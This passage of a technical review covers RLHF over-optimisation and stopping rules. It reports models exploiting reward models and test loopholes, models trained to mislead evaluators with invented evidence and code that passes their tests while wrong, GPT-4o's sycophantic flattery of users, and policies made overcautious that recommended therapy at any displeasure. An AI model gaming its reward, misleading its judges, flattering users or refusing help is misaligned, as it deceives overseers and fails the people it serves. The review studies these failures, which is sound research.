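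A KL limit takes the least extra computation of any stopping rule, because the software already estimates KL on every batch, but the right limit differs between projects. Bai and colleagues found that models of different sizes, trained against the same reward model, followed roughly parallel lines when reward was plotted against √KL. A developer could therefore train a small model, measure the large model's starting score, and estimate how much KL the large model will need to reach a given proxy reward. The developer still needs some measurement of quality to learn where gold reward peaks.

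A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, can help in deciding when to stop a run. Bai and colleagues split their preference data so that they could train policies against one set of reward models and score them with another. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each with held-out reward models of all seven sizes. Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter model.

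A gap between the training reward model's score and the held-out reward model's score shows that the training score has become inflated, but the policy may still be improving. A fall in the held-out score is a stronger reason to stop. However, the held-out score can fall too late, because two models trained on similar data may reward the same fault. Holding back half of the comparisons also weakens the reward model used for training.

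Having people compare checkpoints avoids relying on a reward model. Bai and colleagues call this the rigorous test, though slow and expensive. When they had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training, the policies had improved significantly, but not in line with the reward model's predictions. The shift towards unfamiliar answers explained a significant part of the mismatch.

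Comparing checkpoints by win rate is expensive because it takes many judgements. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even contest by two standard errors takes 400 comparisons, and distinguishing 52% takes 2,500. Neighbouring checkpoints near the peak may differ by less than that, but choosing the wrong one there matters little, so it makes sense to compare checkpoints that are far apart. Judges can also penalise only the faults they notice.

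*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes using a fall in any of several public benchmark scores as the signal to stop a PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks included GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). This rule can catch a loss of skills, but it would miss a policy that has become long-winded or evasive while keeping its knowledge.

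The rule also triggers easily by chance. Suppose five benchmarks have levelled off and each is equally likely to go up or down at the next evaluation. If they move independently, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%.

Zheng and colleagues monitored answer length and perplexity, but both also change in successful runs. In the same 7-billion-parameter run, average length rose steadily with reward from the start, so stopping when answers first got longer would have ended the run with almost no training.

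### Detecting the turn automatically

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists early-stopping indicators as an alternative to changing the proxy. A simple rule is to evaluate the policy at regular intervals and stop when its score falls twice in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this rule into the software that shares GPUs among training jobs. The software would then end the run, keep the best checkpoint and free the GPUs.

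Waiting for a second consecutive fall before stopping filters out some noise. If a score has levelled off and only fluctuates at random, the next value is lower half of the time. Two falls in a row have a probability of only 1/6, because they require three scores in descending order, which is one of six equally likely orders.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with simpler ones in a simulation where 60% of RLHF runs over-optimised and 40% kept improving:

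| Stopping rule | Over-optimising runs that it stopped | Stopped runs that were over-optimising |
|---|---|---|
| Stop halfway through | 100% | 57.1% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| Stop after two falls in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Stopping rules based on a fixed time or on training loss did no better than stopping runs at random, since about 60% of the RLHF runs were over-optimising. Loss levelled off at a similar point in good and bad runs.

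The success of the two-fall rule depends on how Zhang and colleagues built the simulation. They programmed the evaluation score in the over-optimising runs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline. The rule could detect this decline through moderate noise, but real runs may not have such clear peaks, and a real evaluation may not track quality so well. The rule also needed frequent evaluation. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, but evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because there was rarely time for two falls before the run ended.

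Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers instead of falling scores. They train a reward model to compress each answer into a list of numbers, z, that keeps what is relevant to human preference and discards the rest. They then measure how far the answer lies from the supervised model's answers:

D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

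Here m and S are the mean and covariance matrix of z over the supervised model's answers. Because of S, a given distance counts for more in a direction where those answers hardly vary. If their z values follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, so software can flag any answer whose D² is so large that fewer than 1% of the supervised model's answers would reach it. The warning to stop is a rise in the share of flagged answers to well above 1%.

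In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, while ordinary RLHF answers were not. GPT-4 labeled which answers were exploits, so the method may miss faults that GPT-4 doesn't detect. It also requires this kind of reward model. Like KL, the method measures distance from the supervised model, but harmless changes in wording don't affect the measurement if the compression works as intended.

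In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the turning point before training begins. They study programming tasks with verifiable rewards and known loopholes, and define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploit a loophole. Their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else for each problem, without training a language model. It learns from real runs how these probabilities change.

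After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five more with the same settings was less accurate, with an error of 23.5%. The onset varies so much between repeated runs that copying the stopping step from an earlier run is risky.

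Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, and real runs with the chosen orders lasted 96.6% longer before hacking began. Going from easy to hard problems made hacking worse. The right stopping point therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the reward. But these experiments relied on a program that could recognise the hacks, and a learned reward model for open-ended chat has no such detector.

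### Several rewards with different turning points

A training run has no single good stopping point if the policy has passed its peak on one quality and is still improving on another, even if each peak can be detected perfectly. Bai and colleagues saw this in policies that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Stopping sooner would have reduced the excessive caution but also given up gains in helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

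Developers often add up the scores of several reward models, and a rising total can hide the fact that one of them has been optimized too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied a small case in which GPT-2 had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures as the gold standard.

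In an experiment with two reward models, training on either reward alone made the gold score rise and then fall. The reward value at which the gold score starts to fall is called that reward's proxy point. A surface fitted to the gold score as a function of both rewards had its highest point somewhere other than the two separate proxy points, because the rewards were correlated and training on one also moved the other. Finding each reward's proxy point separately is therefore not enough to decide when to stop training on both.

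Their solution gives each reward a target, θ_i, and adjusts its weight during training. One version looks for

max over π, min over μ ≥ 0, of: −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ_i μ_i (v_i − θ_i)

where v_i is the policy's average score from reward model i and μ_i is that model's current weight. After each round, the software changes the weight by

μ_i ← μ_i + η (θ_i − v_i)

with η setting the size of the change. If the target is 0.8, the score is 0.6 and η is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1. If the score later reaches 0.9, the weight falls by 0.05. A reward that is too low gets more attention, and one that has passed its target gets less.

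In this version, weights cannot fall below zero. A reward past its target eventually drops out of the objective, but its score may keep rising if training on another reward pushes it up. A stricter version allows negative weights, which push the score back towards its target. In both versions, training can stop maximizing each reward at a different point.

The method improved the gold score in the dialogue task, but someone still has to find the target scores. Moskovitz and colleagues found them either with several complete runs or with one run in which a search procedure adjusted the targets using periodic gold measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model. It describes repeating PPO without a KL penalty, finding the turning point in each run with a gold model, and choosing the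 most conservative turning point. Choosing a target score therefore requires much the same evidence as choosing when to stop.

### How much further more data lets a policy go

A developer who collects more comparisons should be able to optimise further before over-optimisation sets in. Aouad and colleagues estimate how much further. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, their upper limit on the gain in gold reward is roughly

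gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among possible answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula comes from a simple model in which each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. A budget of K nats is enough to choose the best of about e^K answers, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Choosing the best of those gives the other limit, apart from a small constant. The lower of the two limits determines the possible gain.

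Suppose M = 10,000 and p = 0.1, so that pM = 1,000. The data can support a budget of about ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, and a gain of up to 3.7σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget to 9.2 nats and the maximum gain to 4.3σ, an increase of about 15%. Another tenfold increase would again add 2.3 nats to the budget, but would raise the maximum gain by only 12%. Keeping half of the comparisons for a held-out reward model reduces the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

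Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The upper limit flattens beyond the recommended budget but does not fall, so it does not explain why answers would get worse.

Their experiments tested how the peak gain depends on the amount of data, M. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, only slightly better than ln M (0.990). The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

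These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of answers from a fixed model, with no human labels and no PPO. PPO uses KL much less efficiently, so the extra 2.3 nats may not carry over. The value of p is also unknown in practice, so the formula can help estimate how much to raise an existing budget but not what the budget should be. Still, the budget in the formula grows only logarithmically with dataset size, which is a reason not to loosen the KL limit tenfold when the dataset grows tenfold.

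### The cost of stopping too soon

Gao and colleagues' law for PPO gives an estimate of what a badly timed stop costs. Let d be the square root of the KL at which the run stops, d* its value at the peak, and c = d/d*. Substituting the position of the peak into the law gives

gain at d / gain at the peak = c (1 − ln c)

The fitted coefficients cancel, so this ratio is the same for every reward model that follows the law. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so c is roughly the number of steps taken divided by the ideal number.

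| Steps taken, relative to the ideal | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 75% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 150% | 89% |
| 200% | 61% |
| 300% | −30% |

Stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the gain, while running for twice as long as ideal loses 39%. At three times the ideal length, the model is worse than before training. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore lean towards stopping early. An error of 25% in either direction loses only about 3% of the gain. The estimates for very short runs are less reliable because the law fits the beginning of training poorly. The table also assumes that gold reward peaks, and in a run where it keeps rising, stopping early only loses reward.

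Karwowski and colleagues prove that a stopping rule can guarantee that gold reward never falls if the developer knows how wrong the proxy might be, though this guarantee can mean forgoing further gains in gold reward. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The average of each reward then rises fastest in one direction, and the proxy's error is the angle between its direction and the gold reward's. The rule requires an upper bound, θ, on this angle.

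Training first moves in the proxy's direction, until it reaches the edge of what any policy can do and has to turn along it. Let φ be the angle between the current movement and the proxy's direction, and let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. The true reward might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when the proxy rises at less than sin(θ) times its maximum rate per unit of distance. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy's rate of increase drops below half of its maximum.

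The rule prevented a decline in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if most would still rise. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed. Calculating these positions for a language model would also be difficult.

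DeepSeek's developers used a much simpler rule. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that a model used as the source of reward becomes easier to exploit as training continues. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, they relied on supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They used GRPO, not PPO, but the reward problem is the same. The last stage of reinforcement learning, which mixed reasoning tasks with general-purpose prompts, raised the model's score from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers. A short run can evidently bring a large measured gain, although they did not report how a longer run would have compared.

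## When the evaluation used for stopping is itself mistaken

Human comparisons of checkpoints measure approval, which may peak at a different point in training than quality does. People may approve of an answer because it is correct, or because it is confident, flattering or hard to check. If training makes answers more convincing without making them better, approval keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, and a developer who picks the checkpoint people prefer stops too late.

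Gao and colleagues' experiments could not show the effect of a mistaken evaluation, because they treated the gold reward model's score as the truth. Real projects have a gap between the reward model and its judge, and a second gap between the judge's opinion and what people actually want. Lambert points out that RLHF also relies on labellers in a controlled setting wanting the same things as the eventual users.

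For answers that are either right or wrong, the approval rate is

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that judges accept, and f is the share of wrong answers that they accept, known as the false-positive rate. Suppose that c is 50%, t is 70% and f is 40%. Approval is then 55%. If a later checkpoint is correct only 45% of the time but f has risen to 65%, approval is 67%.

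### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two options and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained it with PPO in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on human ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

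The second task was programming, using problems from APPS. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues first watched how evaluators checked programs, and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The researchers imitated this with a training reward that accepted any program that passed the two easiest benchmark tests for its problem, whereas a correct program had to pass all of them, 34 on average. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, and those verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

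For the final comparison, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
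|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the rates before and after are measured on the same questions.

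The other two columns show where the extra approval came from. Accepting an additional answer raises approval, and it also raises the error rate if the answer is wrong or lowers it if the answer is correct. If correctness stayed exactly level, accepted wrong answers grew by half the sum of the two changes, or about 8, 11 and 14 points in the three rows. In programming, this growth accounts for the entire gain in approval.

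After PPO, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for its choice. The earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed its mistake. Programs generated after PPO were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, and wrong ones often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the new program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the old one 58.3%, but only the old one failed the evaluator's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

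Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and the false-positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the cause was the training reward rather than PPO itself. However, the study compared models only before and after training, so it does not show when during a run approval and correctness diverge.

### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found that the question-answering policy had rarely been given enough of the passage to answer. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% lacked the information needed. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The policy therefore had little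 chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether it had.

Chandna and colleagues first used the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. The original researchers had told them that the information was deliberately limited, because real evaluators often lack time to read long documents.

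When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but restored the cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The cuts explain why the model could not learn the task, but the original decline in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or its prompts. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming experiment, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has rerun it without those limits.

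Wen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that PPO can train a model to persuade when the reward cannot measure correctness. But the size of the effect is weak evidence about RLHF in a pipeline where the model and its judges have the information they need.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

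In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

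A made-up example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The correction leads by 0.5 points when the weights are 80% and 20%, but the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points when they are equal. If the KL coefficient β is 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the correction over the flattering answer by about 22,000 in the first case and divides them by about 150 in the second.

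OpenAI's checks before release mostly favoured the update. Scores on its fixed test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' response, despite the testers' impressions.

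*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's own account says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, some people inside the company noticed a problem that did not show up in the metrics.

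The episode shows that a plausible measure of approval can favour the worse model. A developer who used the same A/B test to choose between checkpoints could have made the same mistake. The episode can't show that the run should have ended sooner, although it is often cited as an example of too much RLHF. OpenAI has said that it used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, but neither account names PPO or another algorithm, mentions a KL penalty, gives the signals' weights, or explains how the company decided when to stop.

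After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

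Restoring an earlier checkpoint only fixes a fault if the checkpoint predates it, and OpenAI's return to an earlier version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and that the company did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

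Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which weights each answer by e^(r/β). Let p be the reference policy's probability of agreeing with the user. Let m₁ be the average weight of its agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of its correcting ones. The probability of agreeing then changes by

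p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If p is 20% and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one, agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 0.5. If the model initially agrees with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, agreement rises to only about 0.3% at β = 1.

With a strong KL penalty, whether agreement rises or falls depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, the optimized policy agrees 17% of the time at β = 2, 21% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 0.5. If a training run passes through similar policies, a sycophancy test early in the run would look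 reassuring.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the people who label comparisons. It depends on the average log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, which can differ from how often they prefer it. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, they prefer it about 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly would favour correction on average.

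To see how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling selected more sycophantic answers on those prompts and less sycophantic answers on the others. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor, though that comparison alone can't isolate the cause.

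They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people with a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. The conjecture is untested, but it is a reason not to treat user ratings as a neutral check on a reward model trained with independent labellers.

### A penalty on agreement

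The proposed correction subtracts an amount λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement on a given prompt is

λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀))

In the first example, with a constant one-point advantage for agreement, λ is 1 and agreement returns to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this correction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum, so it changes as little else as possible. The correction does not reduce any sycophancy already in the reference policy.

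Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is impractical, so they suggest a single value that prevents an increase on average. They did not train a model with the correction but cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

The correction requires identifying which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. This is difficult because users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a polite, neutral answer can resemble a mild endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors, which would bring back over-optimisation with the detector as the new proxy.

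### Better-supported judges and targeted tests

How severe these failures are depends on what the judges could see and what the developers tested, and both can improve. Chandna and colleagues' rerun supports this, although it changed the model and prompts as well as restoring the passages. Wen and colleagues' experiment with true correctness as the reward also supports it, but that reward requires tasks with known answers. For harder tasks, Wen and colleagues list several ways AI could help human judges, such as writing critiques, debating an answer or generating test cases, but they note that most studies had not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

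Shapira and colleagues' targeted test compares agreeing and correcting answers. It needs only a reward model and some sampled text, so a developer could run it before training. In their experiments, it predicted which way best-of-n sampling would move the model. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy before April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022.

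The evidence that such tests improve finished products is weaker. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. A comparison by Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the improvement can't be credited to the new tests alone. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) after the rollback expected only small improvements from targeted interventions without deeper changes to training.

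Commercial pressure can also conflict with test results. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Targeted tests also cover only the faults developers thought to look for. A test for agreement with users would not have caught the programs in Wen and colleagues' study, which fooled evaluators by passing simple tests.

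## Whether better reward models or other algorithms remove the need to stop

Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place and ends training before the policy exploits too many of them. Developers can also try to reduce the errors by combining several reward models, reshaping their scores or collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, or they can replace PPO with another algorithm. Most of these remedies raise the peak in gold reward or delay the decline that follows. The few experiments where the decline disappeared used a gold reward model in place of people.

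### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two lower the reward when the models disagree.

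Suppose that five reward models score a sound answer and two exploits:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 0, 0, 1, 1, 5 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean still favours the first exploit over the sound answer, while both cautious rules reject it. No rule catches the second exploit.

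Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, which were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. They also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators.

With best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, even with flipped labels. With PPO and no KL penalty, they reduced the decline in gold reward but did not eliminate it. A small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented the decline over 3,000 steps without itself lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

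Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human comparisons. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models five times. On held-out comparisons of summaries and of dialogue, the 25 models' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Similar accuracy on familiar answers is therefore weak evidence that reward models will affect a policy in similar ways.

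Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit posts, a single reward model selected summaries that a larger reward model scored above the supervised model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. Under PPO, the separately pretrained ensembles also over-optimised least often. But separate pretraining is expensive, and the members of each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared a pretraining run.

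Even the varied ensembles had faults in common. After PPO training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Since the labels didn't favor lists, the reward models seem to have learned to reward them by extrapolating in the same way. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

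Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where PPO takes the policy. Agreement among the reward models is poor evidence there that a score is right. The flipped labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment may have been an easier test for ensembles, because random errors do not consistently favour lists or long answers.

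The amount of over-optimisation measured also depends on which model judges the outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. They measured more over-optimisation when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons.

### Reshaped scores and merged models

Another approach limits how much a policy can gain from a very high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed maximum. Their method applies the sigmoid function to a centred score:

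shaped reward = σ(r(x, y) − r₀)

Here r₀ is the score used for centring. In the Bradley–Terry model, the shaped reward is the predicted probability that a person prefers the answer over one that scores r₀.

The earlier three-answer example shows the effect. Answer A is useless, B is good, and C exploits an error, with raw scores of 0, 1 and 5. With r₀ = 0, the shaped rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99, so C's lead over B shrinks from 4 points to 0.26. The optimal policies become:

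| β | A | B | C | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 53% | 7% | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 58% | 28% | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 13% | 86% | 0.13 |

With the raw scores, gold reward peaked at about 0.37. Shaping raises the peak because it preserves more of B's deserved lead than of C's undeserved lead. But C still has the highest score, so gold reward collapses if the penalty is too weak.

In PPO tests on Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, Fu and colleagues found that their reward-shaping method consistently outperformed the others they tried. They describe shaping as only a partial remedy. Developers can also shape a reward by adding terms, such as a bonus for a certain format, but the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added term gives the policy something new to exploit.

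Merging is meant to give some of the benefits of an ensemble while running only one model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy parts of a network into eight "experts". One is always active, while the other seven can specialise in different kinds of input. After training on human comparisons, they merge the experts into one ordinary reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four models. Gold scores with the merged model still declined after their peak, but they ended well above those with an ordinary reward model. A weight of 0.75 on the always-active expert gave the highest peak, 0.5 gave the highest final score, and 0.1 led to clear reward hacking.

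This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies. The ordinary reward model was also a poor baseline. On one helpfulness test, it matched human preferences only 44.6% of the time, worse than chance, while the best merged model matched them 57.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues included ensembles in the benchmark on which their regret-based method did best. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty, and averaged five runs per method:

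| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Information-theoretic reward model | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Regret-based method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Both ensembles had lower peaks than plain PPO. This does not necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, who compared gold reward after a fixed number of steps. An ensemble that lowers the peak but slows the decline would do badly when compared at the peak and well when compared after a fixed number of steps. Such an ensemble would help a developer who cannot find the peak, but not one who can stop there. Wang and colleagues tuned their method using a stronger reward model, so its lead may be smaller in a project without a gold standard.

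### Fresh comparisons during training

Collecting new comparisons more directly addresses the reward model's lack of training data from the current policy. People compare the policy's answers, and the developers retrain the reward model on their choices.

Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. Their paper's introduction says labellers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries 71% of the time to those of a policy trained only with labels on the original model's outputs. Their detailed results put the figure at 64% for Reddit and 65% for news articles. Both policies used 60,000 labels. Fresh labels made no clear difference on the simpler tasks of writing cheerful or descriptive text.

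Continuous collection was also difficult to run. A bug in labelling, reward-model training or PPO could stop the whole process, and the reward model had already trained on some bad labels by the time anyone noticed that a labeller was unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs instead. Their final policy for news articles copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time, and they suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. New labels do not correct shortcuts like this, although they can keep a reward model up to date with what labellers prefer.

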